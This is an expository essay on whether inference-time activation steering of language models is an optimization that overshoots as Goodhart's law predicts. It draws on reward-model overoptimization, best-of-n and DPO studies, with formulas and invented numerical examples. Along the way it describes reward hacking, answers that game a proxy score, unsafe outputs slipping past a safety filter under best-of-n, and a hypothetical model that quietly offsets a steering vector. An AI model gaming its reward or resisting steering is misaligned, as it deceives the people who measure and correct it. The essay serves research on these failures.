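# Is inference-time steering a form of optimization pressure that fails as Goodhart's law predicts?

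## What steering does and what Goodhart's law says

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining the model or editing the prompt. A program adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state as it generates text. A well-chosen vector can make the model answer the same prompt more cheerfully, refuse more often, or bring up weddings. Weak steering has little effect, stronger steering brings out the trait, and very strong steering exaggerates the trait and then makes the output nonsensical.

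Engineers who train models against an imperfect measure of quality see a similar curve, in which real quality improves for a while and then declines as the model's score keeps climbing. They usually attribute the decline to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Whether steering fails for the same reason is unsettled. The answer matters in practice because a better measure would fix the problem if strong steering exploits a flawed measure, but not if it simply breaks the model.

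### From activations to a steering vector

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96), and at each layer every token has an activation, the vector of numbers the model has computed for it so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that each layer takes the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The running total, which is the token's initial embedding plus the output of every layer so far, is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

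Since the layers work by adding to the stream, an outsider can add to it too. In most programs, adding values to loosely chosen memory locations would produce rubbish, as Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) remarked in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Steering works, to the extent it does, because models seem to encode many high-level concepts as directions in activation space, so moving an activation along one of these directions strengthens the corresponding concept.

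Take cheerfulness. To find its direction, one collects some cheerful texts and some texts that are not cheerful, runs the model on all of them, and records the activations at one chosen layer. The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages:

v = (1/N) Σ h(yᵢ⁺) − (1/M) Σ h(yⱼ⁻)

Here h(y) is the activation for a text y, the N texts marked + are cheerful, and the M texts marked − are not. Averaging matters because a cheerful text is always about something else too, such as a birthday, and averaging over many texts should cancel out those other topics. Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over many pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) studied concepts including joy and optimism.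 They had a model write 500 responses in the desired manner and compared these with either 500 responses in the opposite manner or 500 that a model wrote from an empty prompt. The choice affects what v means, since cheerful minus gloomy is a different direction from cheerful minus ordinary.

Steering itself takes one line:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. Zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative value pushes the output towards gloom. The program adds the scaled vector at the chosen layer, at some or all token positions, and every later layer computes with the altered activation. In fixed steering, the vector is computed once from examples, as it is here. In searched steering, a program tries different directions or strengths and keeps whichever scores best.

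### Two readings of "more cheerful"

One way to gauge a model's cheerfulness is to measure the projection of an activation h onto v, meaning how far h lies along v. The dot product v·h gives this projection up to a constant factor. *Neural Transparency* (2025) projects the activation at the end of a chatbot's instructions onto a trait vector and uses the result to predict how strongly the chatbot will show the trait. The projection then serves as a proxy, a quantity that people measure or push because it stands for something else, called the target.

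Steering raises the projection by construction:

v·(h + αv) = v·h + α|v|²

Because the squared length |v|² is positive, the projection rises linearly with α, whatever the model then writes. A two-dimensional example shows how little this guarantees. Suppose activations average (4, 3) on cheerful texts and (1, −1) on other texts, so that v = (3, 4) and |v|² = 25. An activation of (2, 1) has a projection of v·h = 10. Steering at α = 1 moves it to (5, 5) and raises the projection to 35, while α = 4 moves it to (14, 17) and raises the projection to 110. By this measure the last activation is very cheerful, but it is also more than four times as long as the average activation on cheerful texts, and later layers may never have received a similar input. The increase is also guaranteed only at the layer where the vector is added, because later layers can cancel what earlier ones wrote. Elhage and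 colleagues saw hints that some components of a transformer do this.

The other gauge is an external judge, usually a second language model, that reads the output and rates how strongly it shows the trait. Steering is meant to raise this trait score, but the increase is not mathematically guaranteed. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of prompt for building vectors. All seven gave a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis covering 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality, Braun (2025) found that steering was more reliable where the positive and negative examples separate cleanly along the steering direction. The projection is therefore a better proxy for some traits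 than for others, even before steering is applied.

Discussions of steering often switch between the two gauges, and neither exactly measures the target. A person who steers for cheerfulness wants a suitably cheerful response that still answers the prompt, so researchers also rate coherence, meaning whether the output is readable, relevant and responsive to the prompt. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the trait is emoji use and the prompt is "What is machine learning?" An understeered model defines machine learning in plain prose, a successfully steered one includes emojis in the definition, and an oversteered one prints only a row of emojis. A judge who rated only the presence of emojis would give the oversteered output full marks.

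### Goodhart's law and reward models

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it as a means of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes the idea more precise. Every state s of a system has a true value G(s), the goal, and a measured value M(s), the proxy. A decision-maker who cannot observe G accepts only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. Raising c increases optimization pressure, which is the strength of the preference for outcomes that score high on the proxy. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between M and G to collapse.

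In language models, the standard case is the reward model. Developers cannot have a person rate every answer, so they train a second network on human judgements to predict how much people would like an answer, and use its score as the proxy. One way to raise the score is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler way is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n means more optimization pressure.

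To compare such methods, researchers need a common scale for how far each has moved the model, and they often use the KL divergence. For a changed model π and the original π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

with the sum running over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the changed model concentrates on answers that the original would seldom have given.

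Overoptimization is pushing the score past the point where the target starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a trusted scoring model, the gold reward, as a stand-in for human preference. It occurs under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### The four variants, with steering in mind

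Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, and each has a possible counterpart in steering.

The regressional variant is the mildest and cannot be avoided. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, selecting for a high proxy selects for both a high goal and lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In steering, the difference of means also includes whatever else happened to set the cheerful texts apart, so part of every push goes towards those other features. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered hard towards optimism, the most likely next words included "cheerful" and "optimism", but also "religious". Regressional error makes a proxy wasteful, but in this simple noise model the goal still rises on average as the proxy does, so this error alone cannot explain a curve that turns down.

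Extremal Goodhart can occur in steering. It happens when the proxy reaches values at which its old relationship with the target no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register and the reading stops tracking the damage. A strong enough steering push moves activations off-manifold, where they are unlike any that ordinary input produces and a higher projection need not mean a more cheerful answer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the output stops depending on the prompt as steering strength grows without bound. Transformers rescale activations to a standard size before using them, so as αv becomes far larger than h, only the direction of v remains in the limit.

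In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton describe a reward model that has learned to treat length as a sign of quality, because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a purer form, metric manipulation, in which a teacher changes the grades. Steering likewise sets a high projection directly in the residual stream, without any of the usual causes of a cheerful reply. But unlike changing grades, which teaches students nothing, adding v often does make the text more cheerful, and Turner and colleagues take such successes as evidence that the direction helps to cause the output. How far the grading analogy holds depends on what the later layers do with the direction.

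Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. The usual example is the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In steering, the counterpart would be a model whose own computations offset the added vector, so that the projection stays high at the steered layer but the behaviour doesn't change. A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, raises the possibility that models will resist steering and calls for better experiments on larger models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not cover adversarial Goodhart because they judged their models too weak for it.

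Manheim and Garrabrant attribute regressional and extremal effects to selection, which keeps some states and discards others, and causal effects to intervention. Fixed steering intervenes without discarding any states, so metric manipulation is its closest formal match, and the comparisons with regressional and extremal effects hold by analogy.

### Steering "without optimization"

A simpler reason to doubt that Goodhart's law applies is that at least one steering method uses no optimization. A September 2023 forum post announced Turner and colleagues' method, Activation Addition, under the title *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*. The title was fair, because earlier methods had searched for a steering vector by gradient descent, adjusting it step by step to improve a score, whereas Activation Addition runs the model on two prompts and subtracts one set of activations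 from the other. The paper later took a different title but still describes the algorithm as "optimization-free". If a Goodhart effect is by definition caused by optimization, such a method would seem to be exempt.

But steering does make the output worse. Turner and colleagues steered the model OPT to write negative continuations of positive film reviews, and the share of continuations that were negative rose from 17.5% to 43.2%. Perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 8.95 to 24.2. They also reported that they did not understand when large steering coefficients damage a model's capabilities.

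The exemption is also weaker than it looks. Turner and colleagues tuned the strength and the layer, and they concede that finding a good prompt pair takes a search too. Even the subtraction may count as optimization, since *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation* (2025) proves that the mean of differences is, by one formal criterion, the optimal vector for moving negative examples towards positive ones. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from the reward-hacking literature that the gap between proxy and target is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. On that view, it should hardly matter whether the vector came from a search or a subtraction.

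None of this shows that Goodhart's law is at work. Almost any system fails when someone pushes one of its parts well beyond the normal range, and such a failure would also produce a curve that rises and then falls. For example, music distorts when someone turns an amplifier up too far, and we can explain that without a theory of proxies.

### Three tests

The shape of the curve cannot settle the matter, then. A Goodhart-style failure, one in which the target falls because the proxy is going up, should give a yes to each of these questions:

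1. Does the proxy keep rising while the target falls?
2. Does the fall come from the gap between proxy and target, and not from general damage to the model?
3. Does the proxy's own reading hide the fall?

Steering meets the rising-proxy test only if the target actually falls while the proxy rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the discrepancy between measure and goal takes extreme values. A target that only levels off is therefore at most an example of the weak form. If the proxy is the projection, the test is far too easy to pass, because the projection rises without limit and any decline in the output counts. If the proxy is the trait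 score, steering can fail the test, because the score may drop along with coherence. Proxy and target have then both fallen, and there is no divergence to explain.

The fall could have two causes. Suppose we steer a model towards cheerfulness and ask it for a letter of condolence. It might write a fluent letter that is far too cheerful for a grieving widow. The vector has then added what it encodes, and the fault lies in the gap between cheerfulness along v and cheerfulness that suits the occasion. Or the model might repeat one syllable forty times. That letter is worse, but a random vector of the same length might have had the same effect.

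Reward hacking is dangerous in practice because it is concealed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it as a systematic shift towards outputs that maximize the proxy reward while the true reward degrades, so anyone who monitors only the score sees steady improvement. Similarly, an operator who monitored only the projection would see it rise in a straight line while the text deteriorated. Whether the trait score also hides the failure depends on the judge. A judge who rates only cheerfulness may well approve the letter to the widow, but anyone who reads the forty syllables should notice that something is wrong.

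## Experiments on over-optimizing a reward model

To prove that a reward model is misleading, researchers need a second, better measure of quality that they apply repeatedly during optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a gold reward for this, and most later work on overoptimization starts from the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton obtained with it.

### A large model in place of people

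The gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had a language model write pairs of answers to the same prompts and marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. The gold model thus took the place of the human raters who normally supply preferences. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They set the original model's average score to zero and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

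One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a remark about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

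For the horizontal axis they used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, because KL behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n no measurement is necessary, since a formula gives the divergence directly:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural. Ten samples give a KL of 1.40 and a thousand give 5.91, so each further tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3. Two simple curves then fitted the gold reward R:

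Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and b sets how fast the gains erode. The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2b·d, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). With the invented values a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

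| Samples n | KL | d | Gold reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The peak comes at 147 samples, and the whole gain disappears at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples. Halving b would move the peak to d = 4 and double its height. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). This curve cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives Gao, Schulman and Hilton tried either predicted unseen data worse or needed an extra constant.

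They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still held. This is more persuasive than the original fit, because a formula with two free constants can fit many curves that rise and then fall. The proxy score kept rising throughout, roughly in proportion to the distance d when d was large, though no simple formula fitted it well. The proxy and target scores therefore diverged, as a Goodhart-style failure requires.

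### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller b under both methods, so the gold reward rose for longer and fell more slowly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute b mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and they interpret the decline in b as increasing robustness. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance.

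A better grader had a similar effect in a more recent experiment. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two models as graders of medical and scientific answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% of the time. The model trained against the weaker grader peaked at step 200, while the one trained against the stronger grader was still improving at the last checkpoint.

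The size of the model being optimized seemed to have little effect on over-optimization. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger model did not seem to exploit the proxy's weaknesses any sooner, though with only two sizes compared, this result is suggestive at best.

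Engineers often try to prevent overoptimization with a KL penalty, which reduces the reward more as the model moves further from the original. In this experiment, the penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given KL distance from the original model but left the gold reward at that distance unchanged. It gave the same benefit as stopping training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

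Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that KL is a poor scale for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, a difference that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes. A model can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the proxy score or the gold reward. Measuring steering strength in KL would have the same problem. When they plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

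They could not find an equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL divergence allowed to the optimizer. While K is below log M, the gain grows as √K, which is the initial climb in the earlier curves. Once K exceeds log M, the amount of data limits the gain. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and if the quality of answers is drawn at random from a bell curve, the best of 2M lies only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. No optimizer can expect to do better by choosing among answers that the data cover, and the data give no reason to prefer any other answer.

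To test the rule, they used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and raised M from 600 to 300,000. Over this 500-fold increase in data, √log M grows by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies. The results are therefore strong evidence that growth is very slow, but weaker evidence for its exact form.

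The practical advice is to increase the KL budget in proportion to log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The KL of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, so if the budget grew one-for-one with log M, ten times as many comparisons would allow ten times as many samples. However, the theory fixes the budget only up to a constant factor. The rule concerns how high the gold reward can go and does not predict how fast it falls once an optimizer exceeds the budget.

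### The limits of a gold reward

The gold model is also a reward model. In the riddle about holes, it scored the pothole answer higher than "A sponge". Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their set-up captures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. They also note that reward models may be correlated. If the gold model and the proxy share a weakness, an answer that exploits it will score well on both, and the measured failure will be smaller than the real one.

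Researchers try to reduce this problem by making the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the difference in size imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture. Researchers can also split a preference dataset in half and train a reward model on each half, using one as the proxy and the other as the test, but both models then inherit any flaws in the original data.

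According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all earlier studies relied on synthetic settings because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to keep up with training. Its own "non-synthetic" experiment used GPT-4o to imitate human judges. The constants in the fitted curves therefore deserve less trust than the general shape, which has also appeared in experiments without a gold reward model.

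### The same hump without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, without a reward model, to make the answer people preferred more likely relative to the one they rejected. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with seven settings for how far each model could move from the original. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

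The win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew. The largest models with the loosest limits peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The reinforcement-learning formula, with win rate in place of gold reward, fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the rise and fall in win rate than for either formula.

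With no separate scorer to misjudge unfamiliar answers, the cause must lie elsewhere. DPO does define a score implicitly:

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

This score is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer is under the trained model π than under the original model π₀, multiplied by a constant β. The comparisons constrain only the differences in score between answers that someone compared. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote for the reverse. A model fits these data perfectly if it splits its probability evenly between those two answers, but also if it gives each the same tiny probability and puts nearly all its probability on the third, which nobody has rated. In a small artificial task built by Rafailov and colleagues, all three training methods moved probability onto sequences absent from the data.

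Overoptimization thus does not depend on an explicit reward model. But it is unclear how much of the decline is due to overoptimization, because training changes the weights, and ordinary overfitting to a finite dataset could also lower the win rate.

### Why the target turns down

Unfamiliar answers are one explanation for the hump. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives another, in which the proxy is no less accurate at the end than at the beginning. They studied small simulated worlds, such as a grid that an agent crosses, where they could calculate the true and proxy rewards exactly.

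They describe each way of behaving by a list of numbers recording how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each list is a point in space, and the achievable points form a solid with flat faces. The proxy reward and the true reward are both linear, so each rises fastest in a single direction that is the same everywhere. An optimizer that follows the steepest ascent of the proxy starts inside the solid and travels in a straight line. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises as well. When the optimizer reaches a face, it turns to follow the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and the true reward may then fall.

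A simplified example shows how optimizing a proxy can first raise the target and then lower it. Suppose answers vary only in accuracy, which cannot exceed 1, and length, which cannot exceed 4. The target is 3 × accuracy − length, while the proxy is accuracy + 2 × length. Starting from zero accuracy and length, the steepest way to raise the proxy adds two units of length for each unit of accuracy. When accuracy reaches its maximum of 1, length is 2, the proxy has risen from 0 to 5, and the target has risen from 0 to 1. After that, only length can increase, and when it reaches 4, the proxy has risen to 9 but the target has fallen to −1. The proxy's formula was equally wrong throughout, but at first the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss from added length.

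The account also explains why true reward does not always rise and then fall. After the path meets a face, it may still lead towards higher true reward, especially if the proxy and the target point in similar directions. Karwowski and colleagues varied the worlds, the rewards and the optimization pressure, and found a drop in true reward in 19.3% of their experiments. The risk of a drop grows with pressure, because the path bends further from the proxy's direction each time it meets another face.

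That bending can be used to decide when to stop. Each bend reduces the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. Anyone who knows the largest possible angle between proxy and target can calculate the rate below which further progress might harm the target. Stopping there prevented a drop in every experiment. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the world, because the rule is designed for the worst target consistent with that angle.

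### Overoptimization with frozen weights

Reinforcement learning and DPO both change the weights, so their declines could be due to damage to the model. Best-of-n changes nothing inside the model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) worked out when it should still fail.

Every answer that the model might give has a position u in a ranking by proxy score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Best-of-n selects position u with probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. At n = 1 every position is equally likely, but at n = 100 half of the selected answers come from the top 0.7% of the ranking. It then matters whether true quality still rises with the proxy score within that 0.7%. A validation set of 300 ordinary answers would have about two examples there.

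The theorem covers methods in which raising one parameter, such as n, steadily shifts probability towards higher positions in the ranking. It allows four outcomes: the average true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. The last is the familiar hump, which can occur when true quality improves over most of the ranking but worsens near the top. The paper calls reward hacking "inevitable", but that holds only if the proxy fails in this way.

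A further claim in the theorem, that the average can change direction at most once for any bounded true reward, is too strong. Suppose true quality at position u in the ranking is u − u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰. The average under best-of-n is then 0.41 at n = 1, 0.53 at n = 3, 0.33 at n = 100 and 0.46 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The claim holds if true quality changes direction at most once along the ranking.

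When there is a single peak, an algorithm called HedgeTune can find it. The user collects a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, for instance from a more expensive judge, and converts the proxy scores into positions u. HedgeTune then looks for the n at which a small increase no longer changes the average true reward:

∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Here r(u) is the true reward at position u. The same idea applies to soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random but favours high scores by an adjustable amount. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy disagree with the true reward only among the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more samples, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. However, the method needs true scores, and people use a proxy because true scores are scarce.

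The top of the ranking can be bad even when the proxy is right on average. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with definite answers and suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, a right answer usually wins a small contest and a wrong one usually wins a very large contest. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at about

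n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. Suppose the means differ by 1. If the standard deviations differ by 0.4, n* is about 23, but if they differ by 0.2 it is about 270,000. A small difference in spread can therefore decide whether anyone ever sees the decline.

Even if unsafe answers rarely pass a safety filter, best-of-n can return them often when n is large. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, calculate that if 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, pass the safety filter and outscore every safe answer, best-of-n will return one of them about 63% of the time at n = 100 and 99% of the time at n = 500.

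*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used problems with known answers, so it needed no gold model to measure accuracy. It also left the language model's weights unchanged, so damaged weights can't explain a loss of accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a reward model chose among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

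They then trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. It predicts poorly on atypical answers, so they subtracted the size of its error from the reward as a penalty. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. Choosing answers by the penalty alone gave 80.3% at n = 512, well above the result from the reward model alone. This fits the view that the reward model goes wrong mainly on unusual answers. On BigBench-Hard, however, which the small network was not trained on, accuracy under the combined score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%.

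Damage to the model cannot explain these declines, because Llama's weights and activations were the same at n = 512 as at n = 1. The model could already have written every wrong answer that was selected, and selection by score made such answers common. Overoptimization can therefore happen without any training, but in all of these experiments a score or a set of preferences determined which outputs became more likely. Fixed steering also leaves the weights unchanged, but it does not use a score to select among outputs.

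## Whether adding a vector is an act of optimization

Although fixed steering never checks what the model writes, the sum h + αv is the exact solution of an optimization problem. Adding the vector just before the output layer also produces token probabilities that solve a second problem, the one developers set when they train a model against a reward with a KL penalty. These results make a serious case that steering is a form of optimization. Most of the dispute is about how much of that case applies in the middle of the network, where people usually steer.

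### The problem that h + αv solves

Suppose we want to move an activation h to a point x with a high projection on v, but have to pay for the distance. If the price grows with the square of the distance, we should choose x to maximize

v·x − |x − h|²/(2α)

The gradient of this expression is v − (x − h)/α, which is zero at x = h + αv. The steered activation therefore maximizes the expression, and a larger α weakens the penalty on distance. No point within a distance α|v| of h has a higher projection onto v. Take v = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1) again. Steering at α = 1 moves h by 5 units to (5, 5), where v·x is 35. Moving 5 units along the first axis alone gives 25, and along the second axis alone gives 30.

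*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by starting from an optimization method. The method scores an activation by how much more it resembles examples with the trait than examples without it, then moves the activation uphill on that score, with an optional penalty on squared distance. If the dot product measures resemblance, the score is v·x, and one uphill step of size α without the penalty gives exactly h + αv. Ordinary steering is therefore a single step of gradient ascent on a linear score.

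They prefer a different measure of resemblance because the linear score can mislead. In their illustration, the examples with the trait form two separate clusters, and the examples without it lie between them. Cheerful texts, for instance, might divide into jokes and congratulations. The difference of means then points towards the empty region between the two clusters, and no value of α reaches either one. An activation in that region can have as high a projection as the average cheerful text while resembling no cheerful text. Their diagram reports no measurements, but it depicts a gap between a proxy and its target that exists before anyone chooses a steering strength.

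### From activations to token probabilities

The output layer stores a list of weights w_z for each token z in the vocabulary. The dot product of w_z with the final activation gives the token's logit, and the model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If a program adds αv to the final activation, after the last rescaling, each logit rises by α(w_z·v). The new probabilities are

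p(z) = p₀(z)·exp(α·r(z)) / Z, with r(z) = w_z·v

where p₀ is the original distribution and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. The number r(z) measures how strongly the vector favours a token. If "wonderful" has a score of 2 and "table" a score of 0, steering at α = 1 multiplies the odds of "wonderful" against "table" by about 7, and steering at α = 2 multiplies them by about 55.

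The same formula answers a question about rewards. Suppose someone treats r as a reward and looks for the distribution p that maximizes

E_p[r] − (1/α)·KL(p ‖ p₀)

which is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof that the tilted distribution is the only solution. For any p, the expression equals

(1/α)·log Z − (1/α)·KL(p ‖ p_α)

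where p_α is the tilted distribution. The first term does not depend on p, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when p = p_α. Steering harder therefore has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) adds two facts about tilting, in the setting of models that generate their output from noise. The average reward never falls as the strength rises, and no other distribution reaches a given average reward at a smaller KL.

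A sampler could also produce these probabilities without changing any activation. It would draw a token from the unchanged model, keep it with probability exp(α(r(z) − r_max)), where r_max is the highest score in the vocabulary, and otherwise draw again. This is selection in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because it keeps some outcomes and discards others. At the output layer, fixed steering therefore produces each text with the same probability whether it is carried out by intervening on the activation or by selecting among tokens.

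All of this holds for one token at a time, given the text so far.

### What a given strength costs in KL

In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out how far steering at this point moves the token distribution. For small α,

KL ≈ (α²/2)·Var(r)

where Var(r) is the variance of the scores under the original probabilities. The square root of KL is then about α·√(Var(r)/2). So for weak steering, α is proportional to the distance d that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used as the horizontal axis of their reward curves.

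The constant of proportionality depends on the prompt and on the direction of v. A vector that raised every logit by the same amount would have no effect on the probabilities, however long it was, while another vector of the same length might change them drastically. This is why Entesari and colleagues measure a steering vector by its effect on the output distribution rather than by its length. For the same reason, two different vectors may not apply comparable pressure at α = 2.

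### An example with three tokens

Suppose a reply begins "I'm", and the next word is "ready", "glad" or "yippee". The unsteered model gives these words probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The steering vector gives them scores of 0, 1 and 3 for cheerfulness. Their true values to the person reading the reply are 0.5, 1 and 0. These numbers are invented, but the table follows from them exactly.

| Strength α | Mean proxy score | Mean true value | KL |
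|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 0.42 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 0.09 | 3.92 |

Weak steering helps because it moves probability from "ready" to "glad". Stronger steering moves it on to "yippee", which reaches a probability of 91% at α = 3. The proxy keeps rising as α increases, but the true value peaks at about α = 0.76 and then falls almost to zero.

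As α increases, the mean true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the proxy r and the true value u under the current token probabilities, so the turning point comes where that covariance reaches zero. The correlation between r and u falls from 0.72 at α = 0 to −0.87 at α = 2 because the mixture of tokens changes, while each token's score and true value stay the same. This is almost literally the extremal variant of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, since "yippee" makes up only 1% of ordinary output and someone who validated the proxy on that output would have found it quite good.

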